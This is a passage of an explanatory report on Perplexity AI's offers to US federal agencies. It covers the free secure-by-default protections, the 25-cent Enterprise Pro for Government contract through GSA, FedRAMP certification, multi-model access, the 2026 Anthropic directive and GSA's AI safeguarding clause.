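# Perplexity for Government and Perplexity AI's sales to US federal agencies

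## What does Perplexity offer the US government, and how do agencies buy it?

Perplexity AI is an American company that runs a search service built on large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. When a user types a question, the service searches the live web and a language model writes an answer from the results, citing the pages it used, where a conventional search engine would return a list of links. The model may be Perplexity's own or one from another company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Texas State University, in *Perplexity Free Trial*, tells its staff and students that the citations let them verify the information or read further. A cited answer can still be wrong, since the model can misrepresent the page it cites. In late 2025 the service had more than 30 million monthly users, according to Washington Technology's *GSA, Perplexity ink first direct-to-government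 OneGov deal* (2025).

Since September 2025, Perplexity has made two offers to the US federal government. Perplexity for Government is a set of free protections for federal staff who use the company's public website. Enterprise Pro for Government is a version of Perplexity's paid workplace product, which an agency orders under a contract. The names are easy to confuse, and press coverage often mixes up the two offers. Washington Technology, for example, wrote that the company had announced "Perplexity Pro for Government" in September, a name that matches neither offer. Readers can't assess a claim about Perplexity's security or its use in government without knowing which offer it concerns.

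### The free protections and the paid product

Perplexity announced both offers on Monday, 8 September 2025. This date is inferred from SOFX's *Perplexity AI Unveils Secure Tools for Federal Workforce*, published on 9 September, which dates the launch to Monday.

The free offer works through Perplexity's public site. When the site detects a visitor on a federal network, it automatically applies extra data protections, an approach the company calls "secure by default". Perplexity promised to "enforce zero data usage" on queries from those networks and said it would not store them, according to Government Executive's *AI platform rolls out tools for federal networks with no data retention*. Visitors also get access to Perplexity's models without a contract or subscription. Eligibility depends on the network, so an employee working outside it would presumably see the ordinary site.

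A third arrangement, easily confused with the other two, gave government employees a free year of Perplexity Pro, the company's subscription for individuals, which normally cost $200 a year. According to *How to get free Perplexity Pro*, a consumer article published by Tom's Guide in late 2025, employees signed up with an official .gov address and clicked a banner on the Perplexity homepage. Pro included a choice of models, analysis of uploaded files, image generation, and unlimited use of a slower, multi-step search. The article mentioned no restriction to federal staff, and state and local governments also use .gov addresses. It listed similar free years for customers of Xfinity, PayPal and Venmo, which suggests that the .gov offer was at least partly an ordinary promotion to win subscribers. The offer did not give agencies a contract or any say in how employees used their accounts.

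The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates shared contracts for the rest of the federal government, announced on 19 November 2025 that agencies could order Enterprise Pro for Government at 25 cents per agency. Like Perplexity's public site, the product gives cited answers from the live web. An agency can also connect it to SharePoint, OneDrive and Outlook, the Microsoft systems in which many agencies keep their documents and email, so that answers can combine web pages with the agency's own files. GSA described the paid product as a complement to the public platform, which is the clearest official statement that the two are separate.

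GSA also describes the paid product in *OneGov IT*, its list of discounted software, as having encryption, access controls and drafting tools made for government work, and restricts it to federal agencies. The public entry doesn't state how many employees one order covers. Only authenticated government users can download GSA's sheet with the latest terms of each agreement.

### Why the offers came in 2025

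Perplexity argued that the free protections were needed because federal employees were using AI without waiting for permission. "Feds are already using AI tools," Jerry Ma, the company's vice president of policy and global affairs, told Nextgov/FCW, adding that most of the use went through public tools and exposed sensitive government data. Ma had some standing to describe the problem, having led emerging technology work at the US Patent and Trademark Office until May 2025, but also represented a company selling a solution to it.

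Figures from OpenAI, a competitor, support the first half of the argument. When it announced ChatGPT Gov, a version of its chatbot for public agencies, OpenAI said that more than 90,000 users at over 3,500 federal, state and local agencies had sent over 18 million messages since 2024. That is about 200 messages per user, which suggests regular work rather than curiosity. However, the count combines three levels of government and doesn't show how much of what people typed was sensitive, so the only support for Ma's claim about exposure is Ma's word.

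Federal policy also encouraged agencies to adopt AI. The White House published its AI Action Plan in 2025, and GSA presented the Perplexity agreement as a contribution to it. GSA also ties its AI deals to two memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that sets management rules for agencies: M-25-21, on how agencies use and govern AI, and M-25-22, on how they buy it. On its *Buy SI* page, GSA credits the plan and the memoranda with speeding up federal adoption. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", GSA's current term for AI.) By September 2025, a seller could therefore expect agencies to be under pressure to adopt AI quickly and GSA to be looking for deals.

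### How a federal agency buys software

GSA exists partly to spare agencies the slow work of running their own competitions and negotiating their own terms for commercial software. It does this mainly through the Multiple Award Schedule (MAS), a standing catalogue of contracts it has already negotiated with commercial sellers. The catalogue covers more than 11 million products and services, according to GSA's *System for award management*. Agencies can order directly from the contractor or through GSA Advantage!, an online shop.

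Before a company joins the Schedule, GSA checks its finances, performance record and business ethics. GSA's contracting officers also compare its prices with competitors' contracts and past prices to judge whether they are fair and reasonable. A Schedule contract runs for five years and has three five-year extension options, so a company can stay on the Schedule for up to 20 years. The contract lets a company sell to agencies but doesn't guarantee any orders. Many Schedule contracts are also open to state, local and tribal governments, as GSA (2026) explained in a sponsored article, but the Perplexity offer is not.

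Instead of joining the Schedule themselves, software makers have often sold through resellers, companies that hold the government contract and supply the maker's product under it. GSA set out to change this with OneGov, a strategy for negotiating prices and terms directly with technology makers on behalf of the whole government. It announced the strategy on 29 April 2025, according to a legal alert, *GSA Announces “OneGov Strategy” to Further Administration’s Focus on Commercial Acquisitions* (2025). GSA said dealing directly would make pricing more transparent, simplify purchasing and improve cybersecurity.

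Many of the early OneGov discounts still went through resellers. GSA calls this an intentional transition period and expects resellers to keep a role in integration, engineering support and compliance after it ends. Perplexity, by contrast, holds its own Schedule contract and sells directly to agencies, an arrangement GSA called the first of its kind for a frontier AI platform. A year later, in late November 2026, GSA was sending agencies to a reseller for the chatbots of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but to GSA Advantage! for Perplexity.

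The benefit to agencies of buying without a reseller is less obvious than the announcement implied. It normally saves them the reseller's markup, but there is hardly any markup to save on a price of 25 cents. The more plausible benefit is that the company that makes the product is also responsible for the contract.

### From an order to lawful use

A Schedule contract sets the seller, price and terms, but it does not give an agency permission to put government information into the product. That permission depends on a separate system with two parts. FedRAMP, the federal programme for cloud security, assesses and certifies a service once so that every agency can reuse the result. An authority to operate is an agency's own decision, signed by one of its officials, to accept the risk of running a particular system.

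If an agency's policy analysts want Perplexity in late 2026, GSA advises the agency to start with the problem they need to solve, check whether a tool it already has would do, and test the product on a small group. If Perplexity still looks like the right choice, a purchasing officer orders Enterprise Pro for Government on GSA Advantage!. Ordering can be quick because GSA has already vetted the seller and negotiated the price. Even with a contract in place, the analysts are not yet allowed to use the product.

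The agency's security staff then confirm that the agency will be using the version FedRAMP certified, and read the certification package, which sets out what the provider protects and what it leaves to the customer. The authorising official, who accepts risk on the agency's behalf, must decide whether this particular use is acceptable. Analysts who ask about published research send the service little that is sensitive, but connecting Outlook creates a different risk because the service can then reach the agency's internal correspondence. Under FedRAMP's guidance, the official's acceptance therefore covers the information involved, the chosen settings and any connections to other systems.

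The official authorises the agency's own information system, which relies on Perplexity as an outside service. FedRAMP tells agencies never to write a standalone authority to operate for a cloud product. Once staff have set up sign-in, logging, record-keeping and privacy controls and the official has signed, the analysts can begin. The agency sends FedRAMP a copy of the authorisation letter and keeps reviewing the provider's security reports for as long as it uses the service. It could also have done the security work before placing the order, because the firm requirement is that authorisation comes before use.

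Certification shortens this process. Under rules that took effect in July 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026), an agency may not demand security material from a certified provider beyond what FedRAMP requires, unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. The agency can therefore rely on the common assessment and focus on its own circumstances.

An agency cannot rely on another agency's decision to authorize Perplexity. According to FedRAMP, a certification supplies evidence, but an official in each department has to give permission. Official and press accounts tend to blur this point. GSA's buying page advises agencies to use an existing authority to operate from another agency, which could be misread to mean that one approval covers every agency. The FedScoop reporter Will (2026) wrote in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* that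 Perplexity's latest certification allows GSA and the Department of Agriculture to use the platform.

GSA announced Perplexity's contract in November 2025, more than ten weeks before FedRAMP first certified the company's enterprise platform. At the time of the announcement, the platform had a designation called AI Prioritization, which moves an AI service up the FedRAMP queue. FedScoop's *Perplexity becomes second AI platform cleared for FedRAMP prioritization* reported this as "prioritized authorization", although the platform was not yet certified. FedRAMP certified it on 1 February 2026 at Class B, the level FedRAMP equates with its older "Low" rating. GSA's current guidance allows for such a gap, since it accepts cloud providers that are still obtaining authorisation. The platform moved up to Class C, roughly the old "Moderate" level, on 28 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP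 Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026).

The free protections are separate from this procedure. They require no order, and the service FedRAMP lists is the "Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform", which covers the workplace product and the interface that lets other software send it queries. A federal employee who uses the public site has Perplexity's promises about data but must still follow their agency's rules on public AI tools. For an agency worried about what its staff are already doing, the free offer may well be an improvement on an unprotected chatbot, but it does not replace an authority to operate.

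### Main dates

- **29 April 2025:** GSA announces OneGov.
- **8 September 2025:** Perplexity launches Perplexity for Government and announces Enterprise Pro for Government.
- **19 November 2025:** GSA announces the direct Schedule contract for Enterprise Pro for Government.
- **1 February 2026:** FedRAMP first certifies Perplexity's enterprise platform, at Class B.
- **28 October 2026:** The platform reaches Class C.
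- **31 March 2027:** The 25-cent offer expires.

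## Are Perplexity's security claims borne out?

Perplexity's security claims are much better supported for its paid product than for the free protections on its public site. FedRAMP and an independent assessor have examined the enterprise platform, while the evidence for the free protections comes from the company's own statements. How much protection they give depends on the exact wording of Perplexity's promises and on whether the site identifies the people the company means to protect.

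### How the site recognises federal users

A website can compare a visitor's network address with a list of federal address ranges and apply different settings when it finds a match. Perplexity's system appears to work this way. FedScoop reported that it identifies most federal networks automatically, and wrote of "whitelisted government locations". The list presumably draws on public registries of which organisations hold which address ranges, on commercial databases that link addresses to organisations, and on signals in the network traffic. If the system misses a network, the agency's chief information officer, its security chief or another authorised official can send Perplexity the ranges.

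Jerry Ma, Perplexity's policy chief, told FedScoop in September 2025 that workers using a federal email domain would also get the protections. An employee's protection therefore depends on the network they use and whether they sign in.

The easiest case is an employee who opens the site on an office computer without signing in. If the office network is on Perplexity's list, the protections apply without the company needing to know who the visitor is. The list is the likely point of failure, because some organisations send their web traffic through a commercial security service. Unless an official had submitted that service's address, it would not look federal, and the employee would get the ordinary site, perhaps without noticing.

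A federal employee's home IP address looks like any other household's, so Perplexity has to identify the employee by an agency email sign-in, unless the computer connects through the agency's network. It is less clear what protections the employee then gets. Government Executive tied the promise of zero data usage to queries from federal networks, while FedScoop described people identified by either network or email as getting "enterprise-level security". Accounts also commonly keep a search history, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to store nothing, and neither report makes clear whether a federal account used at home keeps one.

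Nothing identifies a user as a federal employee on a personal phone with a mobile connection and no government login, so the ordinary consumer terms probably apply. According to Cape (2026), a company that sells privacy-focused mobile service, Perplexity may by default train its models on data from Free, Pro and Max users, so a personal subscription doesn't prevent this. Users can opt out of training, but Perplexity says in its help pages that it may still process their data for running the service, legal compliance and "product improvement".

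Phone use matters because Perplexity justified the offer by pointing to staff who were already using public tools. An employee whose agency blocks chatbots on its network might well use one on a phone instead, where the free protections would not apply.

### What "zero data usage" means

The phrase could mean that Perplexity doesn't train models on a query, that it doesn't keep the query after answering, or both. It can't be literally true, since Perplexity has to use a query to answer it.

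The difference between not training on a query and not storing it matters for government work. An investigator may search for the name of a company that doesn't yet know it is under investigation. A promise not to train on the query keeps the name out of future models, but Perplexity could still hold a copy. Only a promise not to store the query addresses the risk that a breach could expose that copy or a court could order Perplexity to hand it over.

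Government Executive reported that Perplexity promised at launch not to "store or maintain any requests" from federal networks. The company's general terms for paying organisations are weaker. Perplexity promises never to train on Enterprise users' data, but it keeps uploaded files for seven days and lets larger customers set their own retention periods. If "enterprise-level security" on the free site means these terms, it falls short of the launch promise.

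The free protections, as reported, include a stronger promise about storage than the ordinary terms of the paid product. An agency that orders Enterprise Pro for Government should check the retention terms in its own contract, because the September 2025 promise may not carry over.

A workplace product has good reason to keep some data, because agencies have to keep records and investigate misuse, and they can't review deleted queries. Perplexity's *Getting started with FedRAMP 20x Secure Configuration*, a guide for administrators, recommends setting retention to match an agency's records, privacy and compliance requirements. It also recommends audit logs, which can help an agency review what its staff asked and which files they uploaded. An agency may therefore want Perplexity to delete nothing until the agency has its own copy.

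The companies that supply Perplexity's outside models also receive queries. Perplexity says its agreements with these suppliers bar retention and training, and presents this as an added protection for Enterprise customers. The same agreements would have to cover federal visitors who have no contract for "zero data usage" to hold on the free site. They may well, but the reported promise concerns Perplexity's own conduct.

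### Is Perplexity alone in protecting federal users by default?

When GSA announced its agreement with Perplexity in November 2025, the company called itself "the first (and currently only) publicly available AI platform" with secure-by-default guarantees for all federal users, including those without a contract. *Perplexity Secures Government-Wide Contract to Deliver Enterprise AI* (Sharma, 2025) reported the claim without testing it.

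The claim is plausible if it refers only to public websites. For comparison, OpenAI's federally certified service consists of ChatGPT Enterprise and its developer API. OpenAI (2026) told agencies to acquire the service directly from the company, from its reseller or by another purchasing route. That arrangement would not protect a federal employee who opened the public version of ChatGPT.

The broader claim that only Perplexity's protections work without anyone opting in is much weaker. FedRAMP (2025) recorded that ChatGPT Enterprise guaranteed data separation and protection, and staff at an agency that bought it would not each have had to ask for that guarantee. Perplexity can claim to be unique only if buying a product counts as opting in.

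The phrase "all federal users" also overstates the reach of the free protections, which don't cover employees on personal phones or staff on networks that Perplexity has failed to identify. Those networks are covered only after an official submits the missing addresses, which is a form of opting in.

The paid product relies much more on its customers' choices. Perplexity's guide advises administrators to require sign-in through the agency's own identity system, turn off public sharing, restrict file downloads, allow only approved connections to other software, and switch on audit logs where available. The advice on public sharing suggests that users can share publicly unless an administrator prevents it. All of this is normal for workplace software, and an agency would want to make many of these choices itself, but "secure by default" poorly describes a product whose maker recommends this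 much setup.

Perplexity's commercial customers can set custom retention periods and force deletion only if they have at least 50 Enterprise Pro seats or one seat on the more expensive Enterprise Max plan. If the government version has the same threshold, an agency that follows GSA's advice to test a product on a small group might not be able to set its own retention period.

### From priority to certification

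Perplexity had no FedRAMP certification when it launched its government offers in September 2025. Its first official recognition was AI Prioritization. According to FedRAMP (2026), OpenAI joined the priority list on 2 September 2025. By 19 November, GSA was describing Perplexity's enterprise platform as one of only two services with the designation.

FedRAMP set five conditions for priority:

- The service has to offer features that large organisations need, including single sign-on, automatic management of accounts, access based on a user's role, and real-time analytics.
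- The provider has to guarantee data separation and protection. Anything a model learns from a customer's data must stay in that customer's environment unless the customer agrees otherwise.
- At least five of the major agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act must want the service, or the council of federal chief information officers must recommend it.
- Agencies must be able to buy the service through the Multiple Award Schedule.
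- The provider has to be able to meet the requirements of FedRAMP 20x, the faster, more automated route, within two months of acceptance.

Most of these conditions concern demand, availability and features. The second, which requires a guarantee, comes closest to security. Priority was therefore evidence that the government wanted the product and thought it could pass an assessment soon. The fourth condition probably explains why Perplexity's designation and its Schedule contract became public together.

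Perplexity was certified on 1 February 2026, 74 days after GSA's announcement. That was slightly over the two-month target, even if FedRAMP accepted Perplexity only on the day of the announcement. OpenAI took longer. It had planned to finish by early November 2025 but was certified on 9 January 2026, according to its FedRAMP listing. A government shutdown that ended on 12 November probably contributed to the delay.

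The Class B label came later, when FedRAMP renamed its levels on 4 May 2026. FedRAMP also replaced "authorization" with "certification" to avoid confusion with an agency's own authority to operate, according to *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

The platform's move to Class C on 28 October 2026 suggests that Perplexity met a more demanding standard of evidence, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the platform had become safer since February. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the classes as levels of security, but FedRAMP describes them on its marketplace as reflecting documentation and ongoing reporting requirements.

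### What was new in October 2026

Perplexity was the first company to earn a full FedRAMP 20x certification at Class C, under the rules FedRAMP released in June 2026. OpenAI had already reached that level through 20x, announcing its Moderate authorization on 27 April, six months before Perplexity's certification. Will counted OpenAI, the legal software company Filevine and a dozen others as holding Class C certifications from the 20x pilot.

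FedRAMP began publicly distinguishing pilot from full certifications on 21 October, when it started marking the pilots on its marketplace. This was a week before Perplexity's Class C date. The assessment firm Schellman (2026) says FedRAMP opened the full route for Classes B and C on 31 August, so Perplexity was the first to complete a route that had been open for about two months. Will reported that nearly 100 other products, including some from Anthropic, had started the 20x process by early November.

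Being first under the full rules is still significant because they require more than the pilot did. FedRAMP's assessment guidance says the 2026 rules add hundreds of requirements and that an assessor is expected to examine every one that applies, though it expects most of those checks to be quick. But 360 Advanced (2026), the firm that assessed Perplexity, left out the word "full" in its headline, which announced "the first FedRAMP 20x Class C certification". A reader would not learn from this headline that OpenAI already held one from the pilot.

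### What the assessor checked

A 20x assessment centers on a set of Key Security Indicators, each describing a result that a secure service should achieve. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) requires a provider, for example, to limit each user or device to the resources it needs, log and monitor changes to the service, and keep testing its ability to recover from an incident. Will reported that a provider might previously have described such capabilities in a paragraph of prose.

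The provider must then show that its measures exist and that they work. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) illustrates the difference with a firewall. Checking its configuration shows that a rule to block unwanted network traffic is in place, and measuring the traffic shows whether the firewall actually blocks it. EconoTimes reported that at Class C, the provider must validate each indicator repeatedly with at least two automated methods. To check access limits, for example, one program might compare users' permissions with their roles while another tries to open a forbidden file.

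The assessor's job is to test this evidence independently. FedRAMP requires assessors to examine the measures at a technical level, including the underlying code where appropriate, and tells them not to rely on documents or screenshots. 360 Advanced told EconoTimes that it had reviewed the indicators, the automated methods behind them and the machine-readable evidence Perplexity supplied. Assessors may also advise the companies they assess, which is in tension with their independence, so FedRAMP requires them to keep enough distance to challenge a provider's claims and report disagreements plainly.

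The public knows only that Perplexity's platform passed, not how well it did. The findings belong in the certification package, and FedRAMP directs anyone who wants that package to the company. Agencies can read about any failures or disputes before they authorise the product. According to EconoTimes, the certification has no fixed expiry date and depends on continued compliance. From January 2027 an independent assessor must review every indicator at least once a year.

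This is good evidence that Perplexity runs its enterprise platform with reasonable care. But the indicators are general, and most would apply equally to payroll software. They don't measure whether Perplexity's answers are accurate or whether a cited page supports the sentence that cites it.

### Which products and agencies the certification covers

The certification very probably does not cover the free public site, because FedRAMP lists the certified offering as "Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform", which suggests products for organisations and developers.

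The rules leave a little room for doubt. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a provider to include everything likely to handle federal customer data or affect its security, but the provider defines the service on that basis. A visitor without a contract is probably not a customer in this sense, though one could argue that queries from federal staff on the public site are federal data. The two services may well share equipment and staff. If so, some of the assessed safeguards would also benefit the free site, but it would still not be certified. Nothing suggests that 360 Advanced tested the promise of zero data usage there.

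FedRAMP generally excludes software that users install separately, including mobile apps, from its scope. An employee with a paid government account could therefore use a certified service through an app that FedRAMP has not assessed.

Few agencies have authorised the platform, as far as the listing shows. It showed one authorisation in May 2026 and three by early November, according to EconoTimes. The three may come from only two agencies, GSA and the Department of Agriculture, because FedRAMP counts letters of approval and one department can issue several. The count is also a poor measure of how much agencies use the platform. OpenAI's listing showed only one authorisation, and FedRAMP admitted in a blog post quoted by Will that it lacked the data to show how widely agencies were using services certified in the pilot.

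The companies that supply Perplexity's models need separate attention. FedRAMP requires a provider to document the outside services that could affect federal customer data, why it uses them and how it limits the risk. Since 2 November 2026, FedRAMP's marketplace has also listed these services on each product's page and shown which ones hold their own certification. An agency can use that list to check the suppliers of the models it plans to offer its staff.

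## How much model choice do federal users get?

Perplexity lets federal users choose among models made by several American companies, which helps agencies compare models or avoid relying on one. This choice is less distinctive than Perplexity implied, because GSA was already running a multi-model service when Perplexity claimed to be first, and Perplexity's main suppliers also sell directly to agencies. Agencies can also lose access to some models, because the government can order them to stop using a supplier, as it did with Anthropic in February 2026.

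### Which models agencies get

When Perplexity launched its free protections in September 2025, Jerry Ma listed ChatGPT (OpenAI), Gemini (Google), Grok (xAI), Claude (Anthropic) and Perplexity's own Sonar. The lists for the paid product two months later were shorter. GSA named Perplexity, OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of suppliers. Perplexity's announcement, as Sharma reported it, added Gemini but not Grok.

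It is unclear exactly which models the government product now offers. The closest guide is Perplexity's help page for ordinary subscribers, *What advanced AI models are included in my subscription?*. In June 2026 it listed Sonar, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. That list is now old, and Perplexity warns that it changes as the models change.

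Agencies may not get everything on such a list. Perplexity reserved Opus, Anthropic's flagship Claude model at the time, for its more expensive plans. The page listed Opus as available to Enterprise subscribers generally in one line, but only to those on Enterprise Max in another. If the second line is right and the government product follows the commercial Pro plan, agencies would have had other Claude models but not Opus.

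Users can pick a model for each search. If they don't, Perplexity's "Best" mode selects one automatically. Administrators can restrict which companies' models their staff may use, though Perplexity recommends leaving them all on unless the agency has a policy against one.

It is also unclear whether the service FedRAMP certified includes every model. Perplexity's entry on FedRAMP's marketplace listed no models in May 2026, and Will didn't identify any when reporting the October certification. FedRAMP's product pages have described each certified service since 10 November, so an agency can check there before asking Perplexity for the full package.

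The model makers' certifications don't show how much choice Perplexity's federal users get. Anthropic lists three versions of Claude at FedRAMP High, the level above Moderate: its own government service and the versions available through Amazon's and Google's government clouds. This helps a Perplexity customer only if Perplexity sends federal queries through one of those three services rather than Anthropic's ordinary commercial service.

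### What the choice is worth

The simplest benefit is that an analyst can put the same question to Claude and GPT and compare the answers, which is how Perplexity advises customers to find the model that suits them. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because both work from Perplexity's search results. If the search misses an important document, the other model will probably miss it too.

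According to Sharma, Perplexity also argues that model choice protects agencies from outages, changes in a model's behaviour and compatibility problems at any single supplier. If OpenAI's service goes down, for example, an analyst can switch to Gemini under the same contract. But an agency that buys only Perplexity depends on Perplexity's own service, and would lose access to all of the models if that service went down.

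A single contract saves an agency from buying each company's product separately. By late November 2026, though, GSA was also offering agencies discounted deals for Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, so Perplexity's suppliers compete with it for the same customers. If a supplier raised its prices or temporarily withheld a new model, Perplexity could do little except steer users towards another model.

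Perplexity can presumably keep running Sonar whatever OpenAI, Anthropic or Google decide, because it built Sonar on Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) Meta has published for download. But agencies might not be satisfied with Sonar alone, since Perplexity sells the product partly on access to the other companies' models.

### Was Perplexity first?

In GSA's November 2025 announcement, Ma called the product "the first multi-model AI platform" designed for public servants. Taken literally, this was wrong, because GSA had launched USAi, its own service for trying out AI models, three months earlier. USAi opened with models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Washington Technology's *GSA introduces USAi.Gov to streamline AI adoption across government* (2025).

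Amazon's cloud division, AWS, was also offering the government models from more than one company by October 2025. Its *Accelerating government innovation* announced that Claude and Llama had reached FedRAMP High on Bedrock, Amazon's service for developers. Bedrock is a weaker counterexample than USAi because an agency has to build something with it before an ordinary employee can ask a question.

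Ma made a narrower claim to FedScoop, that Perplexity was the first multi-model platform offered under OneGov. This is more plausible because USAi was GSA's own service, not a vendor's product, and the earlier OneGov deals with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each covered only one company's models.

USAi remains the obvious alternative for an agency that cares mainly about model choice. GSA's *Accelerating trusted SI adoption across government* describes it as combining a chat assistant, an interface that lets an agency's own software call models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and a console for measuring use and comparing models. GSA began charging for USAi in September 2026, as Will (2026) reported in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*, and agencies now pay a platform fee plus usage costs. In return, GSA aims to pass on its OneGov savings and handle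 acquisition and testing, according to Bracken (2026) in *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*

An agency deciding which model suits its work would probably learn more from USAi, which has tools for evaluating models, than from Perplexity. Perplexity's live web search with citations is a stronger selling point than the number of models it offers.

### The order to stop using Claude

The government tested the idea of a fallback in early 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of US citizens or to guide fully autonomous weapons. The department denied wanting to do either but insisted on being able to use the model for all lawful purposes. On 27 February, President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately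 cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026). The same day, GSA said it would remove Anthropic from USAi and the Multiple Award Schedule, and the head of its acquisition service announced it had terminated the company's OneGov deal.

Several agencies faced disruption. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* listed the Department of Health and Human Services, whose staff could query Claude, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which had made it available to nearly 10,000 employees. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had recently used Claude to help plan a drive on Mars.

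On 26 March, a federal court in California issued a preliminary injunction, pausing the directive while the case continued. In April, GSA withdrew its announcement and restored Anthropic to its earlier position, promising to offer Anthropic's models in GSA's internal chat tool and on the Schedule (GSA, 2026). Anthropic's OneGov agreement was evidently back in force by September, when *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI* (Robles, 2026) reported that it was due to expire at the end of the month. GSA has since listed a new Claude discount that runs until January 2029.

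It is unclear what Perplexity did with Claude for federal users during these weeks. The directive covered "all use" of Anthropic's technology, which on a plain reading included using Claude through another company's product. But GSA did not mention Perplexity when it reversed course, and Nextgov/FCW and Axios did not discuss the company in their reports on the directive.

The episode still supports part of Perplexity's argument. If administrators could already restrict suppliers in February, an agency using Perplexity could have turned off Claude and kept working with GPT or Gemini without a new purchase, while an agency that had bought only Claude would have had to find a replacement. USAi users had much the same protection, since GSA removed one supplier and left the others. Neither service could preserve access to Claude for staff who had chosen it because it did their work best.

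### GSA's new contract clause

GSA has also been writing rules that make contractors responsible for the AI they supply, which is especially difficult for a company that resells access to other companies' models. It published the first draft of clause 552.239-7001 on 6 March 2026, a week after the president's directive. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would limit contractors to American AI systems with no foreign components. It would also make them responsible for the compliance of any company whose AI they used, even if that company was not a subcontractor.

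Perplexity would have found some of these terms very hard to meet. The draft barred an AI system from refusing a request because of the contractor's or supplier's own policies. Anthropic had just temporarily lost its government business over similar limits. Perplexity has no obvious way to make Claude answer requests Anthropic has trained it to refuse. GSA also wanted a record of which model a system chose for each task and why, which would have applied to "Best" mode. Perplexity already came much closer to meeting another requirement, for direct links to sources and relevant excerpts.

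In June, GSA softened the proposed clause by dropping the rule on refusals and replacing the ban on foreign AI with a duty to "maximize the use of" models under US control (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). Contractors could include incidental foreign components, such as open-source code, if these created no risk of foreign control. They would have to give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a model, which would be awkward for Perplexity because it advertises access to the latest models.

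The June draft also divided the supply chain into four roles: developer, system operator, system integrator and service provider. Going by the names alone, Perplexity might fill all four. It develops Sonar (although Meta made the underlying model), operates the platform, integrates other companies' models with its search index and an agency's files, and sells the finished service to agencies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be developers, and perhaps also operators where they run the models on their own systems. GSA's definitions may divide the work differently.

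GSA received more than 75 comments on the draft. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that the data company Palantir called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider to standards for models it doesn't control. The argument closely fits Perplexity's position, but it is unclear whether Perplexity submitted a comment.

GSA issued the clause in late September as a class deviation, a departure from its usual acquisition rules that serves as policy until the agency completes a formal rulemaking or withdraws it. The clause has been mandatory for new contracts since 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contracting officers can choose whether to add it to existing contracts. Perplexity's 2025 contract is therefore not automatically subject to the clause, though GSA may have added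 it since.

The issued version of the clause requires a contractor to pass requirements down only to subcontractors that handle government data. These probably include the makers of Perplexity's outside models, or the cloud companies that run them, because they receive users' queries. Meta would have no obligations for Sonar if Perplexity runs that model itself, since Meta would never see the data. Perplexity would remain responsible for carrying out the clause and have to use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors.

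Each additional model adds compliance work. A contractor has seven days to report a material change that makes a model notably more biased, less truthful or less safe, so Perplexity would have to watch for such changes in several companies' products. Contractors must also make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model to give accurate and objective answers, but Perplexity can only configure Claude, not retrain it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the softer wording but said in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that officials could still use it to coerce vendors.

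The financial penalty may be trivial. If an agency ends an order for cause, GSA caps the contractor's liability for the cost of removing the system at 25% of the order's value, or about six cents on a 25-cent order.

The remaining limits on foreign AI probably matter little for Perplexity's current models. Contractors need not pass down the foreign-control requirements for fully open models, whose makers publish their code and training data as well as their weights. The exemption doesn't cover models with only published weights, which appear to include Llama. But Llama's maker, Meta, is American, as were all the other model makers on Perplexity's June 2026 list. The limits would matter more if Perplexity wanted to offer agencies an open-weight model from China.

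For a search company, the clause's most important protection may be the one for "government usage context". The term means information that exists because the government used AI and that reveals how the government works or supports inferences about its nonpublic activities. The definition covers patterns as well as individual records. For example, a series of searches about one company's directors, suppliers and bank could reveal an investigation even if no single query did.

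## What did Perplexity want from a 25-cent deal, and what has it gained?

Perplexity wanted a way to reach paying federal customers, and a nearly free product gave agencies a reason to try it. It has gained a direct contract and at least one substantial customer, the Small Business Administration (SBA), which committed about $1.5 million to Perplexity's services in June 2026. There is little sign of wide use elsewhere. The 25-cent offer ends on 31 March 2027.

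### The price and how long it lasts

In a September 2025 press release quoted by Government Executive (2025), Perplexity proposed charging 25 cents per agency "for the first 15 months" and said it was discussing the Schedule with federal officials. GSA announced the agreement in November at the same price, but with an 18-month term.

Eighteen months from the announcement would end in May 2027, not March. Eighteen months from the start of Perplexity's Schedule contract would end in late April, since HigherGov's *Perplexity Ai*, a profile in a commercial database of federal contracts, dates the contract from 23 October 2025. An 18-month term ending on 31 March 2027 would have begun on 1 October 2025, the first day of the government's financial year, so GSA may have matched the term to its budget calendar.

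The price seems to end on the same date for every agency, however late it orders. Sharma reported that Perplexity had announced the price for "up to 18 months". An agency that ordered in early December 2026 would get it for less than four months, and might still be testing the product when the price changed.

The Schedule contract runs until October 2030, so agencies can probably keep ordering after March, but at a different price. Perplexity told customers it had negotiated long-term pricing with GSA, but Sharma's report gives no figure. An agency needs to know the price before its staff come to depend on the product.

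Perplexity's published price for the commercial version of Enterprise Pro is $40 per user per month. At that rate, an agency would pay $72,000 for 100 employees over 18 months, instead of 25 cents. The actual saving depends on how many people one order covers. GSA's public list specifies this for xAI's Grok (everyone in the organisation) but not for Perplexity.

### What direct selling changed

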